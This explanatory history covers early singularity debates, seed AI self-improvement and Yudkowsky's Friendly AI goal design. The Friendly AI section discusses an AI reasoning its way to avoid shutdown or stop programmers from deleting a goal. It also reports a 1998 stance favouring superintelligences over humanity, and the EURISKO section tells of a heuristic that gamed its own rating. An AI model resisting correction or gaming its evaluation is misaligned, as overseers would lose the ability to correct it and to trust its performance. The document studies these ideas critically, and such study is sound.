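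Both arguments count heavily against the idea that posthumans would be incomprehensible in principle. They are much less help to someone trying to predict a posthuman's next action. A small, slow computer can simulate a large, fast one only if it has enough storage and time, and it will finish long after the fast one has. Hanson could reply that understanding the general nature of a mind doesn't require simulating it. He also pointed out that groups already understand and manage systems too complex for any single member. That helps with complexity but not with speed, since a group might explain a posthuman decision very well but only years after it mattered.

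Hal Finney (1998), a programmer who wrote on the Extropians list, answered the animal analogy differently. He argued that insects probably understand nothing, so the fair question is whether their built-in model of the world works around people, and that to a surprising extent it does. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is often the right response, and lice, ants and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans. People might likewise predict some simple facts about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

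Natural selection had millions of generations to fit the behaviour of Finney's insects to large animals, and lice had plenty of contact with humans in particular. We also see only the species whose behaviour fitted well enough for them to survive. People forecasting posthumans before any exist would have no such history, and their position is more like that of an insect meeting a window pane for the first time. Still, the example shows that coarse predictions can succeed where fine ones fail, which is enough to refute "completely unknowable".

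### Predicting from goals and from physics

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay on the three schools uses a chess example to explain the reasoning behind the wall. To know where the program Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue. But a much weaker player who can't foresee a single move can still predict that Deep Blue will probably win, because it is good at chess and its programmers built it to win.

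Bostrom had applied the same idea to the whole future in 1998. Superintelligences would have great power to make the world fit their values, so someone who knew those values could predict roughly where things were heading. People would build the first superintelligences, or become them, and should be able to influence their values. He therefore suggested listing the values that influential people were likely to hold when the first superintelligence appeared. Each value would define an "attractor", the state of the world that contained as much as possible of what was valued, and history would settle into one of these states. He called this the "track hypothesis".

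The method works only if a superintelligence has the values its makers intended. Bostrom said it would unless they made a serious mistake, and Yudkowsky later spent years on how hard that mistake would be to avoid. Bostrom acknowledged that even with the right values, people might be unable to compute, for instance, which arrangement of matter would produce the most pleasure, or to imagine what living in such a world would be like. Knowing the goal therefore allows only a rough forecast with most of the details missing.

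Some predictions about a superintelligence might not require knowing its goal. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, so he rejected Vinge's use of the singularity to explain the Fermi paradox. A civilisation that rebuilds whole solar systems should be visible however strange its thoughts are. Replying to another commentator, the novelist David Brin, Vinge conceded that civilisations destroying themselves would explain the silence better than the singularity did. Bostrom also thought that if there were many competing superintelligences, economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour. Hanson later relied on economics in this way, but Bostrom suspected that there might not be many competitors.

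Bostrom's further objection seems the most damaging. If nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, then nobody has a reason to bring it about in one way instead of another. Any plan to make it go well assumes that some present actions lead to better outcomes than others. Vinge himself assumes this when he urges people to set the starting conditions with care, and Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI depends on the same assumption. In 1998, however, Yudkowsky had claimed that the future was even less predictable than Vinge did. He wrote that evolution, the physics of large objects and game theory would all fail as guides to life after the singularity. He answered the question of what that life would be like with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question.

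The physicist Michael Nielsen, who worked on quantum computing, looked for limits that even the most powerful machine would have to obey. He first asked what "unknowable" could mean. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain who would win, but people could reasonably give Clinton a much higher chance than Dole. A future is completely unpredictable only if there is no reason to think any outcome more likely than another, and Nielsen thought it ridiculous to say this about the world after AI.

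Physics already rules out some outcomes. Faster-than-light signals would allow messages to the past, so they are very probably impossible for anyone. In 1982 two groups of researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only principles that physicists had known since the 1920s. Nielsen concluded that people can find the limits of future technology without knowing what the technology will be. He also mentioned Succinct Circuit Value, a computer science problem that takes an impractical amount of computation even at modest sizes, however clever the programmer.

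These limits are real, but they constrain very little that people care about. We can't predict whether a superintelligence will leave humans alive from the fact that it can't clone a quantum state. Nielsen admitted this, and was unsure whether anyone could say much about future politics or economics, which are hard to forecast even now. Vinge conceded that Nielsen's examples disproved one of his earlier suggestions, that after the singularity any goal a human could state and objectively measure would be attainable.

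### Vinge's answer

Vinge noticed that people he had talked to before mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human's, while the 1998 commentators mostly doubted that superhumans would be unknowable. He told Hanson that he had no "killer argument" that they would be. He then reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress and that it would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

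That is a much weaker claim than "completely unknowable". A person can accept it and still use Bostrom's attractors, Nielsen's physics or Hanson's economics to forecast what comes next, with wider margins of error than usual. Hanson had granted that new kinds of minds might "somewhat thicken the fog of possibilities". Vinge said his intuition still favoured the strong version, but that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view like Hanson's increasingly plausible.

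He described a superhuman mind that would fit it. Its self-aware, decision-making part might be no deeper than a human being. Beneath that part, many unconscious processes would gather and compare information on a scale no brain can manage, so the creature would seem much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. People already depend on mental processes they can't observe, yet they predict one another fairly well.

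Hanson had also complained that "unknowable" worked as a mental block. He said that some of Vinge's admirers scolded anyone who tried to analyse the world after the singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke them. Vinge did not quite do so, but he replied that he enjoyed such speculation and that in a soft takeoff it would be "a matter of life and death". This did not satisfy Hanson. When Vinge repeated his two statements on the mailing list, Hanson wrote "O.K. Uncle" and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. Hanson had wanted to test a theory about timing and speed, but Vinge had left both out of the definition, although he was willing to rank the scenarios he thought most likely.

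### Three schools, and the curves neither side used

Each of the three schools that Yudkowsky distinguished in 2007 has a modest core claim and a strong claim:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date the arrival of AI fairly precisely |
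| Event horizon | Minds better than human ones will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody less intelligent than those minds can predict it at all |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to become smarter still | Each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, until physical limits stop the process |

Yudkowsky placed himself and Good in the third school and Vinge in the second. Vinge's essay belongs in both, since he quotes Good's argument with approval and calls an "intellectual runaway" the essence of the singularity. Yudkowsky listed Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, the futurist Alvin Toffler under accelerating change.

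Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, was the singularity's best-known advocate. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that information technology would encompass all human knowledge and skill, including emotional and moral intelligence, within several decades, and he put the singularity at about 2045. The roboticist Hans Moravec had also used trends in 1988, when he estimated how much computing the brain does and how soon hardware would match it. Vinge reports that most people at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years.

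The other participants' estimates at the workshop show how widely the dates from such a curve can vary. One minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more than most people supposed, which might leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold gap closes in about 20 years, around 2012, and a ten-billionfold gap in about 66 years, around 2058.

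Matching the brain's hardware might also achieve little without the right software. Chislenko wrote that if people could model an insect's intelligence now and had a million times the memory and speed in forty years, they would get "a lot of very fast insects". He distrusted trends in general, and recalled working out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Forecasters had become excited about growth in population, then energy, then space travel, each time shortly before it slowed. Vinge replied that computing deserved special attention because it might plausibly produce superhuman minds, though that is no reason to expect its growth to stay smooth.

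Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's growth curves because unchanged human brains had produced all of that growth, and the same objection applies to Moore's law. He thought that once machines took over the research, progress would run at the speed of transistors, which switch far faster than neurons fire. He could therefore agree with Kurzweil that superhuman machines were coming and still think Kurzweil's extrapolations would fail once those machines were doing the research.

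Hanson was closer to Kurzweil in method, since he too forecast from past growth. But he saw abrupt jumps in the record and expected more, which does not fit Kurzweil's smoothly accelerating curve. Hanson also measured the output of the whole economy, while Kurzweil and Moravec focused mainly on computers. He had pointed out in 1998 that decades of rapid gains in processor speed had barely changed the rate of economic growth.

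A trend in computing power also could not have settled the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky. The price of computation falls for every buyer at once, so a chart of it looks the same whether one project is about to pull far ahead of the others or a thousand firms are advancing together. As Vinge summarised it, Moravec forecast a soft takeoff in which old-style humans keep the Earth while hard competition prevails everywhere else. That is closer to Hanson's crowded economy than to a single runaway machine, but Moravec based it on his view of how such machines would compete, which he could not have derived from a hardware trend.

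## Seed AI: a program that rewrites itself

Forecasts based on Moore's law usually assume that chip designers will keep working at human speed. In a 1996 essay, "Staring into the Singularity", Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the designers were programs running on the chips. He calculated that computing power would become infinite within four years. Over the next six years he worked out a different kind of feedback, in which a "seed AI" improves its own code without waiting for faster hardware.

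### The four-year calculation

Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, quoted the core of the argument on the Extropians list. Computing power doubles every two years. Suppose the researchers are now programs of human ability, running on the latest machines. When the machines become twice as fast, so do the researchers. They still need two years of thinking to produce the next doubling, but those two "subjective" years take only one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, and the series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on totals four years. In Yudkowsky's words, "all you need is recursive Moore's Law", so the researchers would not even need to become smarter.

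The total is always twice the first doubling time. Bostrom gave the doubling time as eighteen months in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which would put the infinity at three years instead of four. The result depends far more on the assumptions about the later doublings than on the length of the first.

One assumption is that a doubling requires only thought. The tenth doubling would last about a day and a half and the twentieth about two minutes, during which somebody would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips. If three months of the original two years instead went to factory work that faster thinking can't shorten, a thousandfold rise in speed would take about six years, after which speed would double roughly every three months. That growth is extremely fast, but it is exponential and never reaches infinity.

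Hanson objected that computing power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had given no detailed reason to expect a doubling every two subjective years. William Kitchen (1996) replied that the first objection missed the point, because the calculation requires only extra speed if the programs start at human level. This seems right, though it yields only very fast human-level minds, which Vinge called weakly superhuman.

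Kitchen sided with Hanson on the second objection. Human designers already benefit from faster computers, which lay out circuits, check designs and simulate the results. There are also many more designers than before. Both have increased the effective work behind each doubling. Kitchen expected machines that took over the design work to produce a curve much like the existing one, perhaps with a shorter but still constant doubling time.

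Whether he was right depends on how quickly the work grows. If each doubling needs *g* times as much work as the last, and the researchers are twice as fast each time, then each doubling takes *g*/2 times as long as the last. The infinite series of doublings then takes a total of 4/(2 − *g*) years, as long as *g* is below 2.

| Extra work needed for each new doubling | Time until the formula gives infinity |
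|---|---|
| none | 4 years |
| 14% | 4.7 years |
| 50% | 8 years |
| 90% | 40 years |
| 100% | never; speed doubles every two years |

The 14% comes from chip industry figures that Thorstad cites, in which research effort rose eighteen-fold over 43 years of steady doubling. It is probably too low because, as Kitchen pointed out, those figures leave out the help that researchers got from better computers. But his constant doubling time requires the work to double at every step. His objection shows that four years is too short, but does not settle whether growth would still run away.

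Eugene Leitl (1996), posting the next day, said the premise that computing power doubles steadily was false. He argued that memory was hardly getting faster, and he expected occasional jumps with long waits in between. Kitchen also saw no natural law behind the two-year figure.

### From faster chips to better code

In the 1996 argument, the researchers' minds speed up but otherwise stay the same. In September 1998 Yudkowsky turned to feedback within software. He released a half-finished draft, announced in *Coding a Transhuman AI* (1998), so that participants in Hanson's discussion of Vinge could use it. He said Max More had prompted it by doubting that human-level AI would lead to superhuman AI. The same evening he posted a shorter companion piece, *Singularity Analysis* (1998).

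The following year, in a post headed *Re: AI* (1999), Yudkowsky said that he had invented the term "seed AI". He defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture, meaning the set of parts that make up the mind and the way they fit together. *Singularity Analysis* describes the process with three quantities. "Power" is the hardware available, "efficiency" is how much intelligence the AI gets out of that hardware, and intelligence is what it uses to find improvements. The loop runs as follows:

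1. Programmers get a weak general intelligence working on a fixed amount of hardware and give it access to its own code.
2. The AI finds a change that makes the code more efficient, so the same hardware supports more intelligence.
3. With the extra intelligence it finds changes that it could not have found before.
4. This continues as long as each gain leads to another of about the same size or larger. If the gains shrink, the AI stalls.
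5. A process that doesn't stall runs until the hardware can support no more intelligence, or until the AI is clever enough to design new hardware and the means of making it quickly. Yudkowsky had nanotechnology in mind. After that, power rises too.

Steps 2 to 4 need no new chips, so factory delays do not slow them down. Good's argument also depended on step 4, the condition about the size of the gains. One of the main subjects of the 1998 exchange was where an AI would be most likely to stall.

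Yudkowsky suggested that a clumsy first version might even help. A crude seed AI could need a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. If it then rewrote itself to be as efficient as a brain, it would need only 1% of the machine to match its old intelligence, and could use the other 99% to surpass it. If programmers wrote very efficient code from the start, on a small machine, the AI would have no such spare computing power and might stay at one level for years.

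An optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster, shows how the loop can fail. A compiler can process its own code and come out faster. But the faster version makes exactly the same kinds of change as before, so a second pass finds nothing new to do. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, put the compiler at the bottom of a scale of self-improvement:

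| Stage | How the AI improves its code | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It applies fixed routines, as a compiler does | The routines run out of things to change |
| 2 | It searches through possible changes | Steady gains require exponentially more computing |
| 3 | It always has some improvement in view, though perhaps a minor one | Only its programmers can make it clever enough to see new kinds of improvement |
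| 4 | Some of its own changes make it cleverer and reveal new kinds of improvement | Each gain may or may not be enough to reach the next |

He left the next stage off the scale because AI researchers considered the subject taboo, but he still described it. In "open-ended" self-improvement, the improvements an AI makes leave it clever enough to see the next set by the time it has used up the current one, with no help from programmers. He compared the process to a ladder and to a row of dominoes. The effect of knocking over one domino depends on how the rest are arranged, and similarly a small improvement might achieve almost nothing or set off a very long chain.

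In the chapter, Yudkowsky also made an early form of his later objection to Hanson's growth curves. Natural selection improved brains, and brains then built up culture, but in each case whatever did the improving stayed roughly the same. He called these processes "weakly" self-improving. In a "strongly" self-improving process, the improvements also change the improver. He concluded that the steady exponential growth of human knowledge set neither a minimum speed for a seed AI in its early stages nor a maximum speed later.

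This removes one reason to expect gradual growth but gives no reason to expect fast growth. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, writing that "we have no idea where the point of open-ended self-improvement is located", or how fast progress would be beyond it.

### EURISKO

The closest thing to a working example was EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "examine extreme cases". Each heuristic had separate parts that other heuristics could inspect and alter, so EURISKO could apply a rule for improving rules to the whole collection, including that rule itself.

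Lenat tried EURISKO on several subjects, including chip design and *Traveller*, a spaceship war game. He entered the game's national tournament in 1981 and 1982 with fleets that he and the program had designed together, and won both times. Lenat supervised the program closely and claimed about 60% of the credit for the first win. He also reported that one heuristic had earned a very high rating by listing itself as a discoverer of other successful rules.

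In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) called EURISKO the best existing example of a seed AI, or of any AI. He had already explained in *Singularity Analysis* why he thought it had stalled. It could improve its rules, and its rules for improving rules, but could not program new "domains", so somebody had to write the concepts and procedures it needed for each unfamiliar subject. Yudkowsky inferred that an AI that doesn't understand its own architecture can only "optimize optimizers". He expected this to be the main bottleneck for a seed AI too, and tentatively guessed that it would be the last one.

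One program is very little evidence of where the bottleneck is. Outsiders could not examine EURISKO's source code, and Yudkowsky conceded in 2002 that Lenat's results were controversial and might have been mildly exaggerated. He complained that other researchers had treated the program as a failed hypothesis instead of borrowing its methods. Even Lenat's next project, the common-sense knowledge database Cyc, apparently did not use them. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers did not borrow the methods because the design was too complicated to copy in an afternoon, but the methods may also have been less useful without Lenat to steer them. EURISKO favours Hanson's side, since its self-improvement was real but eventually stopped, and it relied on a person throughout. Yudkowsky could reply that it never had the ability he considered essential.

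### The claimed advantages of software minds

Yudkowsky argued that even a modest AI would be unusually good at improving itself, because programs are its natural environment. Human programmers read code line by line and work out what each part ought to do. In a large program they lose track and start reasoning about their idea of the code instead of the code itself. He compared them to a blind painter painting one dot at a time.

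Yudkowsky's seed AI would have a "codic cortex", which would do for code what the visual cortex does for sight. *What is a codic cortex?* (2000) explained that it would notice features of code, but would not write programs or set goals. An unchecked pointer, for instance, would stand out as the edge of a knife does to the eye. One way to build it might be to run every line on a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones, to get a rough picture of what the line does. The AI could then form concepts about the code it perceived, and eventually imagine code that did not yet exist.

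Speed was another advantage. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the chips of 2002 could already carry out billions of steps a second. But a brain does a vast number of things at once, and a computer would have to use much of its speed to imitate that, so Yudkowsky did not conclude that an AI would think millions of times faster than a person. He thought simple, routine thoughts would speed up the most. As an example, he imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov combined with the program Deep Blue, able to wonder how to get a queen to a particular square, examine a million moves in a fraction of a second, and then go back to ordinary thought.

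An AI could also move to a larger computer. Over five million years of human evolution, the front part of the brain grew to about six times the size expected in an ape-like ancestor. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, it grows sixfold in 3.9 years. A project with an impressive result might not have to wait, because new funding could buy hundreds of times as much hardware at once. The comparison shows only how quickly hardware can grow, and Yudkowsky granted that intelligence depends more on software.

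People pass on skills slowly, through words and practice. AIs might copy memories and skills to one another directly, or a project might put all its hardware into a single large mind. Yudkowsky thought that people work in groups because they can't build one big human. He wrote that six humans have a fair advantage over one, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. The example doesn't quite support his conclusion, because six chimpanzee brains are together larger than one human brain. The human must therefore win through better organisation, which pooling hardware does not provide by itself.

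Yudkowsky's most general argument was that natural selection can't make two changes that are useful together but harmful separately, whereas a programmer can change a part and everything that depends on it in a single upgrade. The genetic code, for example, has 64 three-letter "words" but uses them for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Giving one of the spare words a new meaning would allow new kinds of protein, but it would also damage existing proteins throughout the body unless millions of other changes happened at once. Yudkowsky therefore expected the human mind to contain many small refinements and some poor large-scale design that an engineer could improve.

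He also listed human advantages. The brain has about a hundred trillion connections, its cells are naturally suited to recognising patterns, and evolution has tested its simpler parts more thoroughly than any team of programmers could. He warned that an AI would not automatically inherit the strengths of the computer it ran on, and may understand its own code no better than people understand their neurons.

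### Starting far below human level

According to *The Plan to Singularity*, the seed would be "initially dumber than human". In 2002, Yudkowsky argued for this by contrasting evolution with programming. Natural selection doesn't plan ahead, so every part of the brain had to be useful to some animal before general intelligence existed. Our ancestors therefore had very complex brains long before they had general intelligence. Programmers know what they are aiming for, so they can first build a simple version of every necessary part and fit them together into "a complete but imbecilic mind", then use whatever intelligence it has to help develop the parts.

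Such an AI would first work on small pieces of itself, with programmers telling it exactly how to measure success. Even then, it might be useful. Compilers surpassed people at most low-level optimisation without being intelligent, because they are fast and never get bored. Evolution also did not prepare people to program, so an AI with a sense for code might become a better programmer than its makers while remaining inferior to them in most other ways. Yudkowsky's argument for an early takeoff depends on this possibility, because the self-improvement loop requires skill at AI design, not human-level ability at everything.

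An AI can check within seconds whether a sorting routine has become faster, but judging a new way of forming concepts may require knowing what concepts are for, how the rest of the mind uses them, and how the change will affect performance on unfamiliar problems. Yudkowsky accepted this, and the most advanced of his stages for understanding code requires a general idea of intelligence that the AI can connect down to its own source code. He insisted that nobody could start with an unintelligent program and rely on self-improvement to make it intelligent. In a mailing-list post of February 2002, he guessed that general intelligence would take 80% of the effort of building a seed AI, self-improvement 10%, and making it friendly 10%.

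Yudkowsky also thought an AI that reached human level would be unlikely to stay there. Humans were the first species on Earth clever enough to ask about their own intelligence, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the limits on all possible minds lay exactly at the human level. An AI's abilities would probably also be very uneven, which would make "human-equivalent" a poor description of any stage of its development.

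This is a good argument against a universal ceiling at the human level, but it doesn't show that an AI can improve itself past that level. The AI researcher J. S. Hall pointed out that people might be able to build a mind equal to their own, and that this mind might in turn build another equal, without either being capable of unlimited self-improvement. Yudkowsky would also have to claim that the AI's speed, hardware and access to its code would let it build a superior mind, not just an equal one. That is plausible for speed and hardware, but how far access to the code would help depends on the AI's design.

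### What the design specified

Yudkowsky announced a rewritten version of his design in May 2000 with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived", in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000). It grew into "General Intelligence and Seed AI" in 2001 and then into the "Levels of Organization" chapter, which appeared in print in 2007 in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a collection edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. The chapter describes a mind with five levels:

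- Code does the job that neurons do in a brain.
- Sensory modalities, such as vision or the sense for code, detect features and can also run in reverse to produce mental images.
- Concepts are patterns that the mind abstracts from experience and can apply to new images.
- Thoughts combine concepts into structures, much as sentences combine words.
- Deliberation strings thoughts together to explain, predict and plan.

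Yudkowsky illustrated the middle levels by asking readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He pictured a glass pyramid with rounded edges. His mind had to select shape as the relevant part of "triangular", notice that a triangle is flat and a bulb is not, and settle on a pyramid. It then rounded the edges because sharp glass cuts people. All this took less than a second, and he was aware of almost none of it. A program that stores "light bulb" only as a label linked to other labels has no way to do this.

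He thought AI researchers had often made the mistake of leaving out lower levels. A team that didn't know how computers add, for example, might try to store every sum as a separate fact, which would take about eighteen billion billion entries for 32-bit numbers. The team might then blame its failure on a lack of common-sense knowledge about arithmetic. He admitted that the comparison was somewhat unfair and did not prove that real AI projects had failed for this reason.

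The light bulb example shows what a concept has to do, but not how to program one. Yudkowsky said that a constructive account would need to show how a concept applies to sensory images, how to represent it in a way that allows such combinations, and how the system could practically learn new concepts from experience. He expected the difficulties to multiply when all three requirements had to be met at once. He named some of the missing parts in the chapter, such as "symbolstuff" for whatever concepts are made of, and described the chapter's account of the mind as "descriptive rather than constructive".

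The development plan in *Milestones for GISAI* (2001) begins with getting the parts to work separately, then together to produce one "choreographed" thought that the programmers have chosen and set up in advance. The programmers would write a concept such as "three billiard balls" by hand. Later they would delete the concept "three" and put the AI in a simulated world where that concept was obvious and useful, to see whether the AI formed it again. Yudkowsky expected the concept "number" to be extremely difficult. The AI might learn tic-tac-toe along the way. Heuristics that improved other heuristics, as in EURISKO, would run in the background throughout.

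He divided the project into three stages. In the first, programmers would try to reach general intelligence, and any self-modification would be unintelligent. In the second, the AI would begin to understand its own design and replace the original program with machine code of its own. In the third, teaching and extra hardware would bring its skills up to human level, until it no longer needed help.

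The post defines a "hard takeoff" as self-improvement that needs no significant further human input and doesn't stop until the AI is well past human intelligence. Unlike Vinge's use of the term, this definition doesn't specify how long the takeoff lasts. Yudkowsky thought a takeoff would probably begin some way below human level, but he could not rule out a start in the first or second stage. He believed he knew several abilities that would be enough to cause one, but he didn't know which were necessary. An early prototype might therefore take off unexpectedly, so he wanted the work on the AI's goals finished beforehand.

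### The dates, and what came instead

*The Plan to Singularity* set a target of 2010 for completing a seed AI, and preferably 2005. Yudkowsky said these dates were deadlines for finishing before a nanotechnology war could destroy humanity, not the most likely dates. The website *Boys Who Cried AI* records a forecast from 2001, in which he expected the final stage between 2005 and 2020, most probably around 2008 or 2010. Nobody had built the kind of program he described by any of those dates.

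Yudkowsky's estimate of the effort required had also changed a great deal. In 1999 he thought a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding. In his plan, volunteers would develop the basic architecture as open-source software, and companies would build an industry on it by selling tools that helped programmers. The resulting improvements would flow back to a final seed AI project. This plan resembled Hanson's later view that useful tools depend on thousands of small contributions from a large community. After the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note saying that most of this might be unnecessary, because a better understanding of seed AI might allow a private research team to design one with fewer resources. The institute never built a seed AI, so the understanding behind his revised estimate was never tested.

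Progress in AI came largely from an approach Yudkowsky had dismissed. He wrote in 2002 that neural networks could learn many different tasks but were no substitute for general intelligence, and that the search for a simple principle behind intelligence was central to AI's past failures. To build today's large language models, programmers choose a network's overall structure and write a fairly short training program, which adjusts billions of numerical weights to reduce errors on huge amounts of data. These models write code well, though nobody wrote their concepts by hand or built them a codic cortex. Good's 1965 guess of a very large neural network was closer to what was built. Yudkowsky was right, however, that an AI's abilities would be much more uneven than a person's.

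Training networks instead of designing them by hand also changes how an AI could improve itself. A hand-designed seed AI could, in principle, read the code that made it intelligent and edit the relevant part. Most of what matters in a trained network is in its weights, and neither a programmer nor the network can learn much about how it thinks by reading them. An AI can readily edit the training program instead, but it must then train a new model to benefit, which takes time and a lot of hardware. Other advantages on Yudkowsky's list carried over. Developers can copy a trained model exactly, run thousands of copies at once and move them to faster chips.

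Self-improvement of this kind is closer to Good's machine that designs its successor than to a program rewriting itself as it runs. Improvements to training methods can still lead to further improvements. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* puts Yudkowsky's ladder question in a form researchers can try to measure, asking whether the returns to software research are greater or less than one. If doubling the total research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, progress can accelerate even on a fixed stock of chips. But researchers may need ever more computing power to test ideas for better algorithms, in which case the supply of hardware would limit how fast the software improves.

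## Friendly AI: the goals of a self-improving machine

A program that can rewrite its own code can also rewrite its goals. In 1998 Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence as soon as possible and expected it to work out for itself what was worth doing. By June 2001 he had written a nearly book-length document on how to give a machine good goals and make them last, and he thought the future of humanity depended on doing so.

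### Two comments from 1998

Yudkowsky opened his contribution to Hanson's collection of comments on Vinge by warning that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity. He did not know whether superintelligences would upgrade humans or take them apart for spare atoms, but if it came to "Us or Them", he sided with the superintelligences. His T-shirts read "Singularity 2005", which he called a target date, not a prediction.

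His argument for this ran roughly as follows:

1. Nobody yet knows what is ultimately good.
2. Moral questions have true answers, just as factual questions do.
3. A superintelligence would be better than people at finding those answers, more likely to be influenced by them, and better able to act on them.
4. Greater intelligence is therefore worth pursuing as an interim goal, whatever the ultimate good turns out to be.

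He added that the superintelligence would also think of any sound objection and change course. If it did exterminate humanity, in his view, its reasons would be so good that its victims would agree if they were intelligent enough.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that step 2 was an assumption. If morality was only a product of evolution and differed between observers, he wrote, he could be "suicidally wrong". He accepted the risk because he gave rational goals, even hypothetical ones, priority over unjustified desires. Step 3 contains another assumption, that a mind which discovers what is good will want to do it. A machine might understand morality without acting on it, just as a historian can master the rules of a religion without following any of them.

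He also warned against giving an AI arbitrary goals. The meaning of an order such as "serve humans" might drift until "humans" included robots or "serve" meant "exterminate". An AI whose goals rested entirely on reasoning could go wrong too, but he expected bad reasoning to destroy the support for its goals and leave it inert, whereas an AI with imposed goals would keep acting. Such a shutdown would be a valuable safety feature, but he did not explain why faulty reasoning would leave the AI with no goal instead of a wrong one. His rule was never to lie to an AI, and never to try to control it "except with truthful logic".

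Bostrom's comment in the same collection contradicts step 3. He thought it was a mistake to expect any sufficiently intelligent being to revolt and adopt some "worthy" goal. At most, that was a law of human psychology, which a superintelligence need not share. A superintelligence might see its sole purpose as turning the matter in the universe into as many park benches as possible, and it would not change its most fundamental values. The only difficulty he saw with this example was imagining why anyone would build such a machine.

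### Reading human motives into machines

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky treated good behaviour as something programmers have to design. "Friendly AI" meant an AI that benefits people and does not harm them, once it is advanced enough to make plans in the real world. The name describes what the AI does and does not imply that programmers should copy the human instinct for friendship.

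Yudkowsky first tried to dispel fears that he thought came from imagining AIs as people. Someone who punches a human in the nose can expect a punch back, because evolution gave humans an instinct to retaliate. A young AI might only conclude that it should not stand there next time. To invent retaliation, it would have to work out that the blow was deliberate, that the attacker had a grudge against this particular AI, and that hitting back would change how people behaved later. His general rule was that a complex instinct will not appear in source code by accident.

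He applied the same rule to selfishness. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so it produced minds with self-centred goals. An AI would not have such goals unless somebody added them. He also explained why people deceive themselves about their motives. A would-be chief who sincerely overestimates how much good he will do makes better promises than a modest rival and is harder to catch out than a liar. An AI without this evolutionary history has no reason to bias its beliefs in its own favour.

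A machine can be dangerous without malice, as Yudkowsky's own examples show. A traffic controller whose only goal is to move cars quickly might start running over pedestrians without recognising that this is bad. An AI told to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, might convert the solar system into computing equipment. Behaviour that looks selfish can also return as a means to an end. Even a machine with no fear of death has a reason to avoid being switched off if its goal is to direct traffic, because it can't do so once it is off.

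Yudkowsky conceded that a fairly stupid AI might pick up the idea of punching back from human literature, though it might equally burst into tears. This exception matters more now than in 2001, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and can acquire human patterns of behaviour without having evolved them.

### Goals that depend on other goals

The design distinguishes "supergoals", which the AI values for themselves, from "subgoals", which it values only because it predicts they will lead to a supergoal. The value of a subgoal is the value of what it leads to, multiplied by the chance that it will. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, action A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing A has 8.94, so A is worth 14.81 more. An event with an 83% chance of leading to A is then worth 83% of 14.81, or 12.29. If the AI learns that the event does not lead to A, the event loses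 its value at once.

In Yudkowsky's design, Friendliness would be the only supergoal. The AI would improve its own code only because a more capable Friendly AI could help people more. Yudkowsky thought it would be a serious error to make self-improvement a separate goal, even if it looked useful, because the AI would then pursue it even where it did harm. He also argued that Friendliness would not have to overrule competing desires, because actions that did not serve Friendliness would not appeal to the AI.

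The arrangement keeps the 1998 idea that a goal needs a reason, but it puts a definite supergoal at the top. It also concentrates the risk in that supergoal, because if the supergoal is right by definition, the AI cannot discover by experiment that it is the wrong one, as it can discover that a subgoal does not work.

### A goal the machine can be wrong about

Suppose an AI has three supergoals and its programmers want to delete one. Its future self will pursue all three if it stops the programmers, but only two if it lets them go ahead. The AI can therefore conclude from its present goals that it should stop them, even without an instinct for self-defence.

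Yudkowsky's remedy was to make the AI uncertain about its supergoal. He compared three ways in which it might understand what it is trying to achieve:

- It aims at whatever its memory holds under the label "Friendliness". It could then succeed by storing something easier there.
- It aims at a fixed description, such as fulfilling people's requests without violating their wishes. It has no motive to change the description, but it will resist programmers who try to correct it.
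- It aims at something outside itself, which the description only approximates. It then has a reason to keep the aim and to accept a better description.

He called the last arrangement "external reference semantics". The programmers' statements become evidence about what Friendliness is, much as an instrument reading is evidence about the weather. His worked example imagines 100,000 possible worlds in which an AI is considering some action:

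| | Programmers call it friendly | Programmers call it unfriendly | Programmers say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action is friendly (90,000 worlds) | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| Action is unfriendly (10,000 worlds) | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

At first the AI gives the action a 10% chance of being unfriendly. If the programmers object, 9,009 possible worlds remain, and the action is unfriendly in 9,000 of them, so the chance rises to 99.9%. The AI then defers without being forced to, because the objection has changed its estimate.

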